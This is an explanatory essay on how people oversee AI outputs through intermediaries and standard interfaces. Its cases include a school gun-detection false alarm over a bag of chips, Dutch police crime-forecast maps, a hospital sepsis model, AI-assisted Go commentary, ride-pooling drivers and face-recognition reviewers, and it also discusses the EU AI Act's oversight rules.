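# Experts and standard interfaces between AI outputs and human overseers

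## What stands between an AI output and the person who must oversee it?

Police forces, hospitals, courts and schools use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort, score and flag, and they usually keep a person responsible for what happens next. The *output* is whatever the system produces for use: a score, a label, a ranking, an alert, a text or a log of actions. The *overseer* is the person responsible for accepting, questioning, overriding or stopping that output. An intermediary or a standard interface usually stands between the two. An *intermediary* is a person, an organisation or a second AI system that interprets the output for someone else, as a radiologist does when she tells a surgeon what a scan-reading program found. A *standard interface* is a fixed format, scale, display or document that presents outputs or describes the system behind them, such as a percentage, a phone notification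 or a technical data sheet. The *affected person* is the one the AI-assisted decision is about.

Any of these can change what the overseer understands. A display may leave out an estimate's uncertainty, and an intermediary may make the estimate seem more authoritative than it is. People can also act on an error after it has been corrected, as happened at a high school in Maryland in October 2025.

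### One alert, link by link

Baltimore County Public Schools uses Omnilert software to search its security camera images for objects resembling guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old with a bag of Doritos who was waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home from football practice. The first police officer arrived nineteen minutes after the alert, and officers with drawn guns handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends. The four sued the company, the county, the school system and the police in November 2026, and no court has yet ruled on their allegations.

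*What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software estimates how likely it is that an object is a firearm, and the company's staff review whatever passes a set threshold. According to the lawsuit, the estimate for Allen was 90 per cent. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education, which investigated the incident, reported that monitoring had filtered out 96 per cent of the objects the software flagged, and that fewer than 1 per cent of the alerts that reached the district called for notifying the police. Out of 10,000 flagged objects, then, about 400 would reach the schools and fewer than four would warrant a police call. The lawsuit turns this into a false-positive rate above 99 per cent, which the figures don't quite support because, as Matthews points out, some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. But anyone who took "90 per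 cent" for the chance that this alert needed the police was probably far off. The overall figures don't show how far, because they don't separate alerts with high scores from the rest.

Omnilert's monitoring team then looked at an image that "closely resembled a gun being held", a company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner, and forwarded it to the district with a short video and the camera's location. The alert had started as a machine's estimate, but now a person had verified it, based on a picture from the same camera.

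Fifteen people received the notification, five in the school system and ten in the police department, but only a few of them had a decision to make. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's safety professionals validate or cancel each alert, while other staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". The software raised the alert at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 two district safety officials and a police representative had done their job by reviewing and cancelling it.

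The principal was among those who received the alert for awareness. She opened a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* quotes the inspector general's finding that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message". The cancellation was a separate message, so she could miss it while the picture of the threat filled her screen. She told investigators that she noticed it only after police had cleared the grounds. However, in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyers accuse her of overriding the cancellation.

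At 7:17 she contacted the school resource officer, a police officer attached to the school, and he called the local precinct. The officers who arrived at 7:23 were responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon". That report left out that the source was software, that its output was a probability, and that three people had already rejected it. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a second-hand summary of another outlet's story, adds that the principal had written that the object "might not" be a weapon. If that is right, the doubt was still being passed on at 7:17 but had been lost by 7:23. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the complaint alleges that the principal sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to police. The suit also alleges that the responding officers had the picture and did not look at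 it before drawing their guns.

The police showed Allen the image. "It looked like a bag of chips," he said. The company refused to release it, citing its privacy policy. The accounts of what triggered the software also do not quite agree. Omnilert's spokesman pointed to the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector general wrote that the position and angle of the student's hand triggered the system, and that it had not detected a chip bag as a threat. This is a mild case of *opacity*, which means that people cannot tell how a system reached its output.

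Another Maryland district, Charles County, installed the same software in the same year but set up a shorter review chain. Alerts go only to the security team, which reviews them and, if necessary, sends a principal a photograph and asks who the student is. "Principals are not security experts," the district's director of school safety told The Baltimore Banner. He also said the district had had no false positives, though this is his own account and the district is the smaller of the two. Still, the comparison shows that the route from camera to police was a choice, and that a district could change it without changing the model.

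### Explaining, checking and reporting

Intermediaries do three jobs that people easily confuse. Some explain an output, as when an analyst tells a patrol commander what a crime forecast means for tonight. Others check an output for mistakes before it goes further, as Omnilert's monitoring team did. Auditors, inspectors general and the outside organisations that test advanced AI models do the third job, which is to report how often the system as a whole errs and under what conditions.

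Kenwood had plenty of checks, and it got a report on the system a month too late for Allen, but it had no one to explain the alert to the principal. A brief explanation could have said that the alert was a match on shape and posture, that fewer than one alert in a hundred needs the police, and that the safety office decides. Training might have covered this in advance. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators in person before switching the system on, but it produced no attendance logs, and the inspector general could not verify the claim.

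Checking individual outputs and reporting on the whole system are different jobs, and neither can replace the other. A checker's approval covers a single image and doesn't tell the next person about the system's record (whether trained checkers catch the errors at all is contested). A report on the system gives rates, which can't show whether a particular alert is wrong. Such a report also has to answer the right question. The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" because, according to The Baltimore Banner, the software considers objects and movement and takes no account of race or gender. That reasoning is about the system's inputs, so it doesn't settle whether false alerts fall more often on some groups of students than on others. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part.

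### What the human is there to do

After the incident the district's superintendent defended the system on the ground that "humans have to verify", as CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports. Lawmakers often reason the same way. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, cite a count of over forty government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and they complain that policymakers rarely say what the human is for. Without that, nobody can tell whether adding one has worked. They define a "human in the loop" as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and they list nine roles that such a person might have:

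- corrective: catching factual errors, fitting a general recommendation to a particular case, or countering bias
- resilience: taking over when the system fails, or shutting it down in an emergency
- justificatory: giving reasons, so that the decision is more legitimate
- dignitary: protecting the dignity of the people whom the decision affects
- accountability: bearing the liability or the censure
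- stand-in: serving as proof that something has been done, or standing in for other humans and human values
- friction: slowing the process down
- "warm body": keeping a human job in existence
- interface: linking the system to its human users

The interface role, which links a system to its users, is the closest to the intermediary's. Unlike most of the other roles, it doesn't require any say over the decision, so a person can do it well and still have no means of stopping a mistake.

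One person often fills several roles, which causes confusion. Omnilert's reviewers had a corrective role, filtering out false detections, and an interface role, packaging the remaining ones for the schools. The company's stated policy is to send on anything that could be a firearm, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". That rule is sensible for a filter, but it means the reviewers approve detections that only might be guns, and a recipient who doesn't know the rule can easily take their approval as confirmation of a gun.

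Crootof and colleagues call the underlying mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering habit of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Policymakers see a weakness in the algorithm, bring in a human with the matching strength, and assume that the combination will have the strengths of both. Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment fraud offers a test of this assumption. A later audit found that 93 per cent of its accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewed the case. This was not an experiment, and the reviewed cases may have differed from the rest. If the difference was due to human review, it cut the error rate by about half but still left nearly half of the accusations wrong.

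People fall into the role of being accountable by accident. In 2017 the American destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with another vessel and ten sailors died. A display showed which station controlled the steering, but the type was so small that neither of two helmsmen realised the wrong station was steering the ship. The Navy charged the captain with homicide. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators uncovered the reactor core after instruments showed an open valve as closed, and no instrument measured whether water covered the core. From a distance both look like human error, and so does a principal who misses a text message. The inspector general's recommendations address both the staff and the interface. Staff would get more training, and alerts would move from text messages to the Omnilert app, where everyone would see them in the same format.

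### Presence, understanding and power

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, approaches the same problem from the overseer's side. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines human oversight as active involvement in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. It calls oversight "meaningful" when that involvement improves decisions, and treats anything less as a formality. It also examines assumptions that organisations make too readily, such as the assumption that a system will hand over to a human when it meets a case it can't handle. A system can register high uncertainty and still proceed, unless somebody has built in a mechanism for deferring to a human.

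Another of these assumptions is that automation does not affect human judgment. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. The EDPS's example is HART, a tool that police in Durham, England, adopted in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision, but observers cited by the EDPS reported that they frequently followed the rating. Frequent agreement is weak evidence of automation bias by itself, since officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right. When people accept outputs mainly because a machine produced them, the EDPS calls the arrangement "quasi-automation", a term from a 2019 paper by Ben Wagner. It advises presuming that decisions are automated wherever operators rely heavily on recommendations, and designing the safeguards as if the system were acting alone.

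The record is mixed on whether Kenwood was a case of automation bias. The students' lawyer says in Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* that humans "allowed AI to substitute for their judgment", but three reviewers rejected a confident output within two minutes. The principal may have trusted the machine too much, or she may have missed a message and passed a worry to the police. Training people to be sceptical of AI would help with the first problem but do little for the second.

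Overseers need to understand an AI output and have the power to act on what they understand, but they often have only one of the two. Understanding an output means knowing what it claims, how reliable it is and when it fails. Acting on that knowledge takes authority, time and a working way to intervene. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how Ofqual applied the algorithm. The pilots in the two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people, had the opposite problem. They held the controls, but their training materials told them too little about an automated system that could push the nose down, and Boeing had misled the aviation regulator about that system.

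Even formal authority may not be enough. The EDPS notes that operators hold back from overriding a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. It recommends confidence scores and a clear rationale for each output, which help operators understand the output but don't address that fear. At Kenwood, the people who understood the alert had the authority to cancel it, but the principal, who did not understand it, could still set a police response in motion. Omnilert said after the lawsuit that "a canceled alert must stay canceled," but no step in the chain enforced this.

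### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act, its 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, asks for understanding and power together. Article 14 covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, among them many in policing, medicine, education and employment. Providers must design such a system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

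- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Other articles cover the instructions a provider must supply and an affected person's right to an explanation.

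The Act does not apply in Maryland, but Kenwood is a fair test of the list. The three reviewers interpreted the output correctly and disregarded it. A stop button would not have helped, because fifteen people already had the alert. Article 14 protects the link between a system and its appointed overseers, but it sets no conditions for people who receive an output and can act on it but have no oversight task.

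None of these duties applies yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as policing and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

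## What happens when a specialist translates an AI output for others?

The principal at Kenwood High School had nobody to explain the gun alert to her. When the Dutch police introduced software that predicts where and when crimes will happen, they created a job to explain its output. Lauren Waardenburg, Marleen Huysman and Anastasia Sergeeva studied the people who did this job from October 2016 to April 2019. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* describes how these intermediaries eventually replaced the software's predictions with their own judgements, and how the police managers they advised never noticed.

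### The map

The police's own data scientists built the software, called the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), and finished a first version in 2013. It divides the Netherlands into squares of 125 by 125 metres and estimates how likely burglaries and other common crimes are in each square during each four-hour block. By 2018, nearly all of the country's 168 police stations were using it, according to *Hotspots and Blind Spots* (Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2018).

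To train it, the data scientists took three years of records for every square. At two-week intervals they noted the values of 47 predictive variables, and whether the crime in question happened in the following two weeks. Nineteen of the variables describe the population, such as the average house price or the number of one-parent households. The other 28 describe past crime, such as the time since the last burglary. A method called logistic regression then finds the weight for each variable that best fits the records, and calculates a probability for each square:

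p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₇x₄₇))

Each x is the value of one variable, each b from b₁ onwards is that variable's weight, and b₀ is a constant. If the sum in the inner brackets is 0, the probability is 50 per cent; if it is −3, about 5 per cent. The software compares the probability with set thresholds and colours the square on a weekly map, darker for a higher probability. The map doesn't show which variables made the sum large. The data scientists kept data about individuals out of the model to prevent profiling.

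Police managers hardly looked at the map, and one told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." After a trial in five cities in 2015, evaluators from the Dutch police academy proposed that intelligence officers should prepare the predictions for managers. The officers would update them for local events, such as the arrest of a burglar, add details such as the methods burglars were using, and explain why CAS expected a crime in a particular place. Until then, the officers had worked in a back office, looking things up in police databases. The lead developer, whom the researchers call Dennis, told Waardenburg and colleagues that the old job was to collect data, staple the printout and give it to the boss.

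The assignment was flawed from the start. The data scientists wanted the officers to find the causes behind the predictions, but saw no need for the officers to understand the model, since "they just get the maps". The model could not have supplied the causes anyway, because a regression finds variables that are correlated with crime, which may not be the ones that cause it.

### Messenger, interpreter, curator

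The researchers observed for 565 hours and conducted 33 interviews, mostly around one intelligence department of about fifteen people in a large city. They describe the officers there as moving through three roles.

As *messengers*, the officers copied everything. Each week they made 168 selections in a drop-down menu to cover every four-hour block for four crime types, and typed the predictions into a Word document. An entry might list burglary, Monday, 12:00 to 16:00 and the name of the neighbourhood. The officers were afraid of leaving out a prediction that might come true. They also wrongly assumed that the managers knew what the list was based on, and the managers showed little interest in finding out. One manager, Rudy, said that he and his colleagues quickly ignored predictions that were too broad.

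So the officers tried to become *interpreters*. They asked the data scientists for a tool that would show why a square turned red, but got a list of the variables. Then they went through the police records themselves. CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. People who come home to a burgled house can only give a range of times, such as between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m., and the officers concluded that CAS was counting these burglaries at 8 a.m. They suggested a different method, but the data scientists replied that theirs was the only scientifically proven one. When an officer pointed out that CAS was predicting car break-ins in places that didn't allow cars, Dennis answered that it really was a parking area.

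Talking to the police went better. Managers wanted short, concrete advice, and Rudy said the predictions would start to make sense if the officers "dared to add suspects". The officers cut the weekly document from an average of 28 time blocks to five, and from 56 locations to two. They dropped whatever made no sense to them, including burglary predictions when there had been no burglaries the week before. They added local details such as outdated locks or a nearby rehabilitation centre for ex-convicts, and sometimes a suspect's name and picture.

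Some of this worked against the design of CAS. The officers were discarding forecasts for places with no recent burglary, which are the forecasts most likely to give the police new information. The intermediaries also brought individuals back in after the data scientists had left them out of the model to prevent profiling.

Burglaries in the station's area fell by 47 per cent in one year. The station won a national award for this, and the managers gave most of the credit to the algorithm, though they had no comparison to support that. The researchers mention that criminals may have been moving from burglary to cybercrime. Besides, the managers were by then getting only two of 56 locations, which the officers had picked by hand.

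The head of the intelligence department eventually told the officers that human intelligence was smarter than algorithmic systems and that they could use their own. This made them *curators*. They had the local IT desk build an Excel tool that sorted and counted past police reports but made no predictions. They looked for problems there first, and sometimes checked afterwards whether CAS gave the same result. The managers ended up seeing a single slide with brief advice and no source. One slide recommended testing drivers for alcohol and drugs on weekend nights at certain locations. The head of department wanted to keep the choice of tools away from the managers. They looked at their phones during the presentations and usually followed the advice on the slide.

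The managers' trust was based on a belief that was no longer true. One of them, Harry, had started following the recommendations because he assumed that people who knew CAS well had thought about them. Waardenburg and colleagues saw something similar among police officers, who grew more confident that the algorithm was objective while the advice they received was becoming more subjective.

### How opaque was the model?

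The researchers explain all this by the opacity of machine learning. They say the officers met an "impassable" boundary, gave up on understanding CAS and fell back on data they could inspect. This is hard to reconcile with the use of logistic regression, which is one of the more transparent ways of making a prediction by computer because the calculation is one weighted sum. Wendy, an intelligence officer, wanted to know what was behind each prediction, even if it was only the top three factors. Anyone with the weights could have told her by taking each coloured square, multiplying every variable by its weight, subtracting the same product for an average square, and listing the three largest differences.

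Such a list would have been flawed, because overlapping variables, like the number of recent burglaries and the time since the last one, share their weight in ways that can mislead. The researchers also report that the size of the dataset and the number of predictions made the logic opaque in practice, even to the data scientists. But the data scientists could still have given the officers a rough top three. Instead, they said that the mathematics probably went beyond human reasoning.

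Much of the opacity was organisational. The data scientists worked in another building and met the officers about twice a year. The officers' best finding, about the burglary times, concerned how the data scientists had coded the police reports, which two people could have worked through together using a few reports. The researchers call CAS a relatively simple algorithm and mention that the siloed organisation hindered contact between the groups. They treat these points as limits on how far their findings generalise, but the points look more like a rival explanation for those findings.

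A more open model would still have left problems. Another officer, Fred, said the reasons mattered to him because the police should patrol a square that was red because of past burglaries, but should warn residents to improve their locks if it was red because they had money. He could have learned from the weights which reason applied, but not who the burglars were, and access to the weights would not have made the managers want a longer explanation. The officers also gained from the change, moving from a back office to a place in management meetings. Once managers were following their advice without asking where it came from, the officers had little reason to bring that up.

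A close study of one department can't separate these causes. The pattern probably extended beyond that station, because intelligence officers from across the country also discussed the need to replace the predictions when they met near the end of the fieldwork. A better test would add a second station that used the same model but showed officers the reasons for its predictions.

### Who decides that a model is good enough?

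Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, studied the builders' side of this relationship. They interviewed 21 people who work on data and algorithmic systems for the Dutch police and observed four of their online meetings. Most of the interviewees had been in the job for less than two years and knew little about operational police work. The interviewees worked on many different systems, so their comments are not specific to CAS.

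The data professionals had a lot of freedom. Managers often couldn't say what they wanted, so the data professionals suggested something and the managers agreed. The data professionals also judged when a system was good enough for a pilot or a launch, and twelve of them conceded that there was usually no benchmark for this. One described a dashboard that had to turn green before his application could go live. Asked what made it green, he said such standards were things "data scientists just kinda make up".

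Fifteen of the eighteen who discussed the matter considered user satisfaction the most important test. It would have been a bad test for CAS, because the satisfied users were managers who had been reading the intelligence officers' work.

The interviewees cared about privacy, fairness and public safety, but Fest and colleagues were struck by how little this affected the decision to launch. They list the arguments that interviewees used to distance themselves from responsibility. The most common, made by 85 per cent, was that the organisation was complicated, with managers making some of the decisions, colleagues reviewing the code, and a human always having the last word. Twelve said their system was still an experiment. About half felt far removed from citizens. One of them said that "no one gets shot because I put something at the top of a list", then added that it does actually happen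 that way. Others said it was too early in the project to think about values.

An intermediary makes this kind of distance easier to keep. The CAS data scientists left the intelligence officers to interpret the predictions. The officers at first left this to the managers, and the managers left it to officers who they believed understood the model. Fest and colleagues attribute the distancing to the unclear duties of a new profession, and they want the police to divide responsibility explicitly. One project their interviewees mentioned was a toolkit for explaining AI models, but it is meant to help data professionals report their own decisions, so it would not necessarily have given Wendy her top three.

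### Nurses and the sepsis model

If opaque models turn intermediaries into curators, this should happen most with deep learning, where a prediction comes from a very large number of individually meaningless weights. Since November 2018, Duke University's hospital has used a deep learning model called Sepsis Watch to estimate how likely patients are to develop sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. Elish and Watkins, in *Repairing Innovation*, followed the model's introduction for two years.

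Royer (2020), in *Repairing Innovation*, a summary with the same title as the report, describes how the model's output reaches a physician. The model uses the patient's record, a tablet app shows the risk to a rapid response nurse, and the nurse contacts the emergency physician, who makes the final decision. The nurses therefore had to bring doctors a risk score that neither could inspect, against the usual direction of authority. *Disruption and Repair*, a Data & Society talk with a Duke nurse practitioner and the programme's manager, recounts that the nurses drew on what they knew about the team's schedules. PS News (2023) adds that the project needed new communication protocols, training materials and considerable care with workplace politics.

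Elish and Watkins call this repair work. A new system disrupts workplace norms and expectations, and someone has to repair them before the system is useful. At Duke, nurses did most of this work, which required emotional labour that went largely unseen and that the hospital undervalued.

But they did keep passing on the scores, although the model was much harder to inspect than CAS. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019), the developers' own case study, emphasizes fitting the system into clinical work over making the model interpretable. (Elish co-authored that study, so her report with Watkins is not quite an outsider's view.) A doctor who hears that a patient is at high risk can examine the patient, and the nurse, who also has clinical training, can find out what became of the case. Nobody can check beforehand whether a burglary will happen on Monday afternoon,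 and if none does, that doesn't show the prediction was wrong. This difference in what people can check seems to explain the difference between Duke and the Dutch police better than the opacity of the models does, but the two cases differ in so many ways that this is only a guess.

The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed the system, claims that Duke has doubled its compliance with the three-hour sepsis bundle since the launch. The bundle is a set of steps, such as taking blood cultures and starting antibiotics, on which American hospitals report to the government's Medicare agency. Higher compliance doesn't necessarily mean that more patients survived. Ford (2025), in *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance*, reviewed the research up to November 2024. According to 2 Minute Medicine's summary, *SEP-1 sepsis management bundle not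 associated with improved mortality*, most of the dozen studies of compliance found no association with lower mortality. All the studies in the review were observational, so they don't prove that the bundle is useless.

A better outcome also wouldn't show what the nurses contributed. BiotechHunter's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, a copy of the trial registration, covers 32,003 participants between November 2018 and July 2019. It defines the intervention as the model, the dashboard and the rapid response team together. Testing all three together is a sensible way to evaluate a service, but it can't show whether the model would do as well with a different intermediary or with none.

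### What Go commentators leave unsaid

*When AI Becomes Routine* (Kwak, 2026) has far more material on how translators talk. Go is a board game in which two players compete for territory, and even professionals find it hard to judge who is ahead. In 2016 the AI program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Programs such as KataGo can now analyze any position within seconds, giving a recommended move and a "winrate", the estimated chance that each player will win. Korean commentators explain professional games to an audience with this estimate on the screen.

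Kwak collected 609 videos from 2016 to 2025, about 1,900 hours in total, transcribed them with speech recognition and searched for sentences that name AI or use its measures. A manual check confirmed 145 of 150 hits. In 54 recent broadcasts, the winrate graph was visible for an average of 97.99 per cent of the time. On BadukTV, the only channel with material from the whole decade, 2.63 per cent of sentences between 2021 and 2025 mentioned AI or its measures, up from 0.38 per cent in the period after AlphaGo's victory. Commentators may have relied on AI more often than they mentioned it, because much of what they said about a position may have come from the graph without including any of the words Kwak searched for.

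When they did bring in the AI's output, they sometimes relayed it, as in "It says to block on this side now", where the Korean verb ending marks the statement as reported without identifying its source. Sometimes they translated it, for example by explaining that Black's chances of winning rise even if the point gap shrinks. They also qualified it, for example by saying that a move might bring the winrate to 55 per cent but a human could not really play that way.

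Kwak argues that naming the machine gives the audience "hooks of contestability", words that let people recognise the source of a judgement and question it. Reading out a winrate or using the reported form gives them fewer. A small sample of 619 live chat messages gives this some support, though Kwak treats the result as preliminary. Viewers discussed the AI in 20.4 per cent of messages sent around commentary that mentioned AI or its measures, compared with 5.8 per cent at other times. Most of these viewers deferred to the AI, though one concluded that KataGo's reading "really is weak". Viewers sometimes named the AI when the commentator hadn't.

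The evidence is more mixed for the larger claim, that commentators name AI as the source less often as its use becomes routine. Among BadukTV's AI-related sentences, the share that named AI without citing a measure fell from 76.4 per cent in 2016–2017 to 40.9 per cent in 2018–2020, then rose to 50.1 per cent. Including a second broadcaster lowers the latest figure to 35.9 per cent, but that broadcaster has no material from the first years. Professional players with their own channels named AI less than the broadcasters did, at 25.2 per cent, but the comparison covers only seven channels, so the difference may reflect the individual channels more than the two kinds of media. Kwak also concedes that the commentators may just be following the broadcasting habit of not describing what viewers can already see.

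A Go commentator who says "This side looks good" while pointing at a move the AI has suggested is presenting the machine's judgement as his own, whereas the Dutch police intelligence officers let their own judgement pass for the machine's. The important difference is that Go viewers can compare what the commentator says with the graph in front of them, while the police managers had only one slide. Such habits also do less harm in Go, because the programs are nearly always right and a viewer who misunderstands them loses nothing.

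### Drivers who have to say something

Some intermediaries did not choose the role and are given nothing to translate. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, Hyundai Motor Group's ride-pooling service in South Korea. Its software puts several passengers in one vehicle and changes the route and the order of stops as new requests come in. A detour that is efficient for the whole group can still make one passenger late, and that passenger complains to the driver.

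The drivers described four ways of coping. They watched passengers in the mirror for signs of trouble when a detour appeared on the screen, and apologised for delays they hadn't caused. They offered explanations, and sometimes changed how they carried out the software's decision by taking a shortcut or letting someone out near the official stop. The system had made these decisions as its designers intended, so fewer errors would not have removed the need for this work.

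The drivers improvised their explanations because they had little training in how the system made its decisions and no access to its reasons. One told passengers that the route had changed because another passenger had joined. A second said that this was the most efficient route overall. Passengers can check the first claim, since they will see the new rider get in, but neither they nor the driver can check the claim about efficiency. Sohn and colleagues warn that such explanations may differ from the system's logic, but their evidence is the drivers' own accounts, so it can't show how often this happens or whether passengers believe what they hear.

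The drivers bear the consequences. Passenger ratings count towards their evaluation, and the system's logs may record a departure from the route without the reason for it. One driver admitted speeding to make up for accumulated delays. The pressure also affects what drivers tell passengers, because they need passengers to calm down and a wrong explanation can do that as well as a correct one.

### When translation turns into substitution

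An intermediary who can't find out why a system produced an output will fill the gap with something else, such as local knowledge at the Dutch police or a plausible story in the Shucle vehicles. This may well improve the advice. The intelligence officers knew things about burglary reports that the data scientists had missed, and a manager with two explained locations was probably better off than one with 56 unexplained ones. Nobody measured whether the officers' choices predicted crime better than CAS did. But the officers' substitution was harmful because the managers couldn't see it. The managers kept believing in a system they were no longer using, so their satisfaction with it was not evidence that it worked.

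The simplest remedy is to mark which part of the advice comes from the machine. The slide about alcohol checks needed one more line saying that the advice came from the department's own analysis and whether CAS agreed. Managers looking at their phones might have ignored that line too, but it would have been on record when the station explained its falling burglary figures. Leaving the original output in view, as the Go broadcasts do, helps even more.

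Labels don't help intermediaries who can't get their own questions answered. The intelligence officers needed a named person on the data science team with a duty to reply, and a way to get an error corrected once they had shown it existed. The drivers need at least a reason code from the dispatch system, so that they don't have to invent a reason. Intermediaries with this kind of support may still set an output aside, but they will do so because they have found something wrong with it, not because they don't understand it.

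Someone should also keep a record of what the intermediary discards. When the officers cut 28 time blocks a week to five, the station could have counted the crimes that happened in the other 23. Comparing the discarded blocks with the chosen ones would have been imperfect, because patrols may have prevented crimes in the chosen ones. But regular burglaries in the discarded blocks would have suggested that the officers were dropping good predictions.

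This matters less when the recipient can examine the subject directly, as a physician can examine a patient, or can question the intermediary at length, as a court can question an expert witness. Without either option, the intermediary becomes the overseer in practice. Whether or not the AI Act's oversight rules would cover a crime map like this one, a police force that gave the required training to its managers would have trained the wrong people, because intelligence officers interpreted and disregarded CAS.

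## Do trained experts catch the errors an AI system makes?

People who review face recognition results decide whether two photographs show the same person. That answer can be checked, unlike the forecast the Dutch intelligence officers were interpreting, which nobody could check in advance. Psychologists have therefore been testing for over a decade whether trained staff catch the software's mistakes.

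Passport offices use face recognition software to find people who apply under a second name. The software compares the applicant's photograph with those on file and returns a *candidate list*, a ranked set of possible matches. A human reviewer then decides whether any of them is the applicant. Standard tests of the software evaluate the list but not the reviewer's decision. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) measured how often reviewers make the wrong decision.

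### Eight faces, eighteen seconds

White and colleagues used real Australian passport photographs and the same software as the passport office. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million photographs and returned the eight most similar. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced the least similar face with a passport photograph of the applicant that was typically six to ten years old. Participants had eighteen seconds to pick out the applicant or say that the applicant wasn't there.

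Twenty-four participants were *facial reviewers*, passport officers with a little training who check candidate lists alongside their other work. Seven were *facial examiners*, specialists who compare faces in detail when someone suspects fraud. Some of them testify in court. The other 48 were students and members of the public with no training.

The reviewers got 48.1 per cent of the lists right, the untrained group 47.6 per cent and the examiners 69.1 per cent. Always answering "not there" would have scored 50 per cent without catching a single fraud, so it helps to look at hits and false alarms separately. A *hit* means picking the right face from a list that contains the applicant, and a *false alarm* means picking any face from a list that doesn't. The examiners' hit rate was 18 percentage points higher than that of the other groups, and their false-alarm rate was about 25 points lower.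 When the applicant was on the list, the examiners wrongly answered "not there" as often as everyone else, so their advantage came from picking fewer wrong faces. In a police search, picking a wrong face may lead to that person's arrest.

There were only seven examiners, and their scores varied so much that a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for examiners in general runs from the low fifties to the mid-eighties. A later study with 87 examiners also found them better than untrained people, so the existence of an advantage is more certain than its size.

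The software makes the reviewer's job harder. In an older experiment, people looking for a face among ten that researchers had chosen were wrong about 30 per cent of the time. White and colleagues' participants made more errors, which they attribute partly to the age of the passport photographs. But the participants also often picked someone from lists that didn't include the applicant, and ageing can't explain those errors. A search through a million photographs finds closer lookalikes than a researcher can find in a small collection, so the reviewer's task gets harder as the database grows.

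### Why examiners do better

Examiners have had more training than reviewers, but the usual courses can't explain the gap between them. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested people before and after four courses that government agencies use. Two one-hour online courses had no effect. A half-day in-person course for 204 staff at an Australian agency had no effect either, although 93 per cent of them believed they had improved, compared with 31 per cent of a group who took a course on resolving conflicts. A three-day course for British police raised scores on a standard test with good photographs. But on a test that resembled their casework, the trainees scored 72 per cent after the course, about the same as a comparison group of students, who scored 71 per cent.

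According to *When experience does not promote expertise* by Towler and colleagues, reviewers' training usually lasts between one hour and five days, and many organisations treat attendance as proof of competence.

Years on the job don't help either. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, had 30 officers compare people standing in front of them with photographs on a screen. The officers accepted 14 per cent of the photographs that showed someone else. Long-serving officers did no better than recent recruits, probably because officers rarely find out whether they were right.

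Selection is a more likely explanation for the examiners' high scores. The Australian Passport Office had no formal selection process for examiners, but people who were good at the work may have sought it out or stayed in it. Natural talent can produce scores this high. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* reports that seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional natural ability to identify faces, scored 76 per cent on the same candidate-list test. Examiners scored 69 per cent and students 46 per cent, and the difference between super-recognisers and examiners could be due to chance.

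Forensic examiners and super-recognisers work differently. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale from "different" to "same", while super-recognisers' answers clustered at the confident ends. Examiners also agreed with each other more. In earlier studies that Towler and colleagues cite, examiners got more information out of individual features than novices did, and turning the faces upside down hurt their accuracy less. Examiners seem to have learned this method, though the three-day course didn't teach it. They may learn it during years of mentoring and feedback from senior colleagues, but nobody has followed a group of trainees for long enough to find out.

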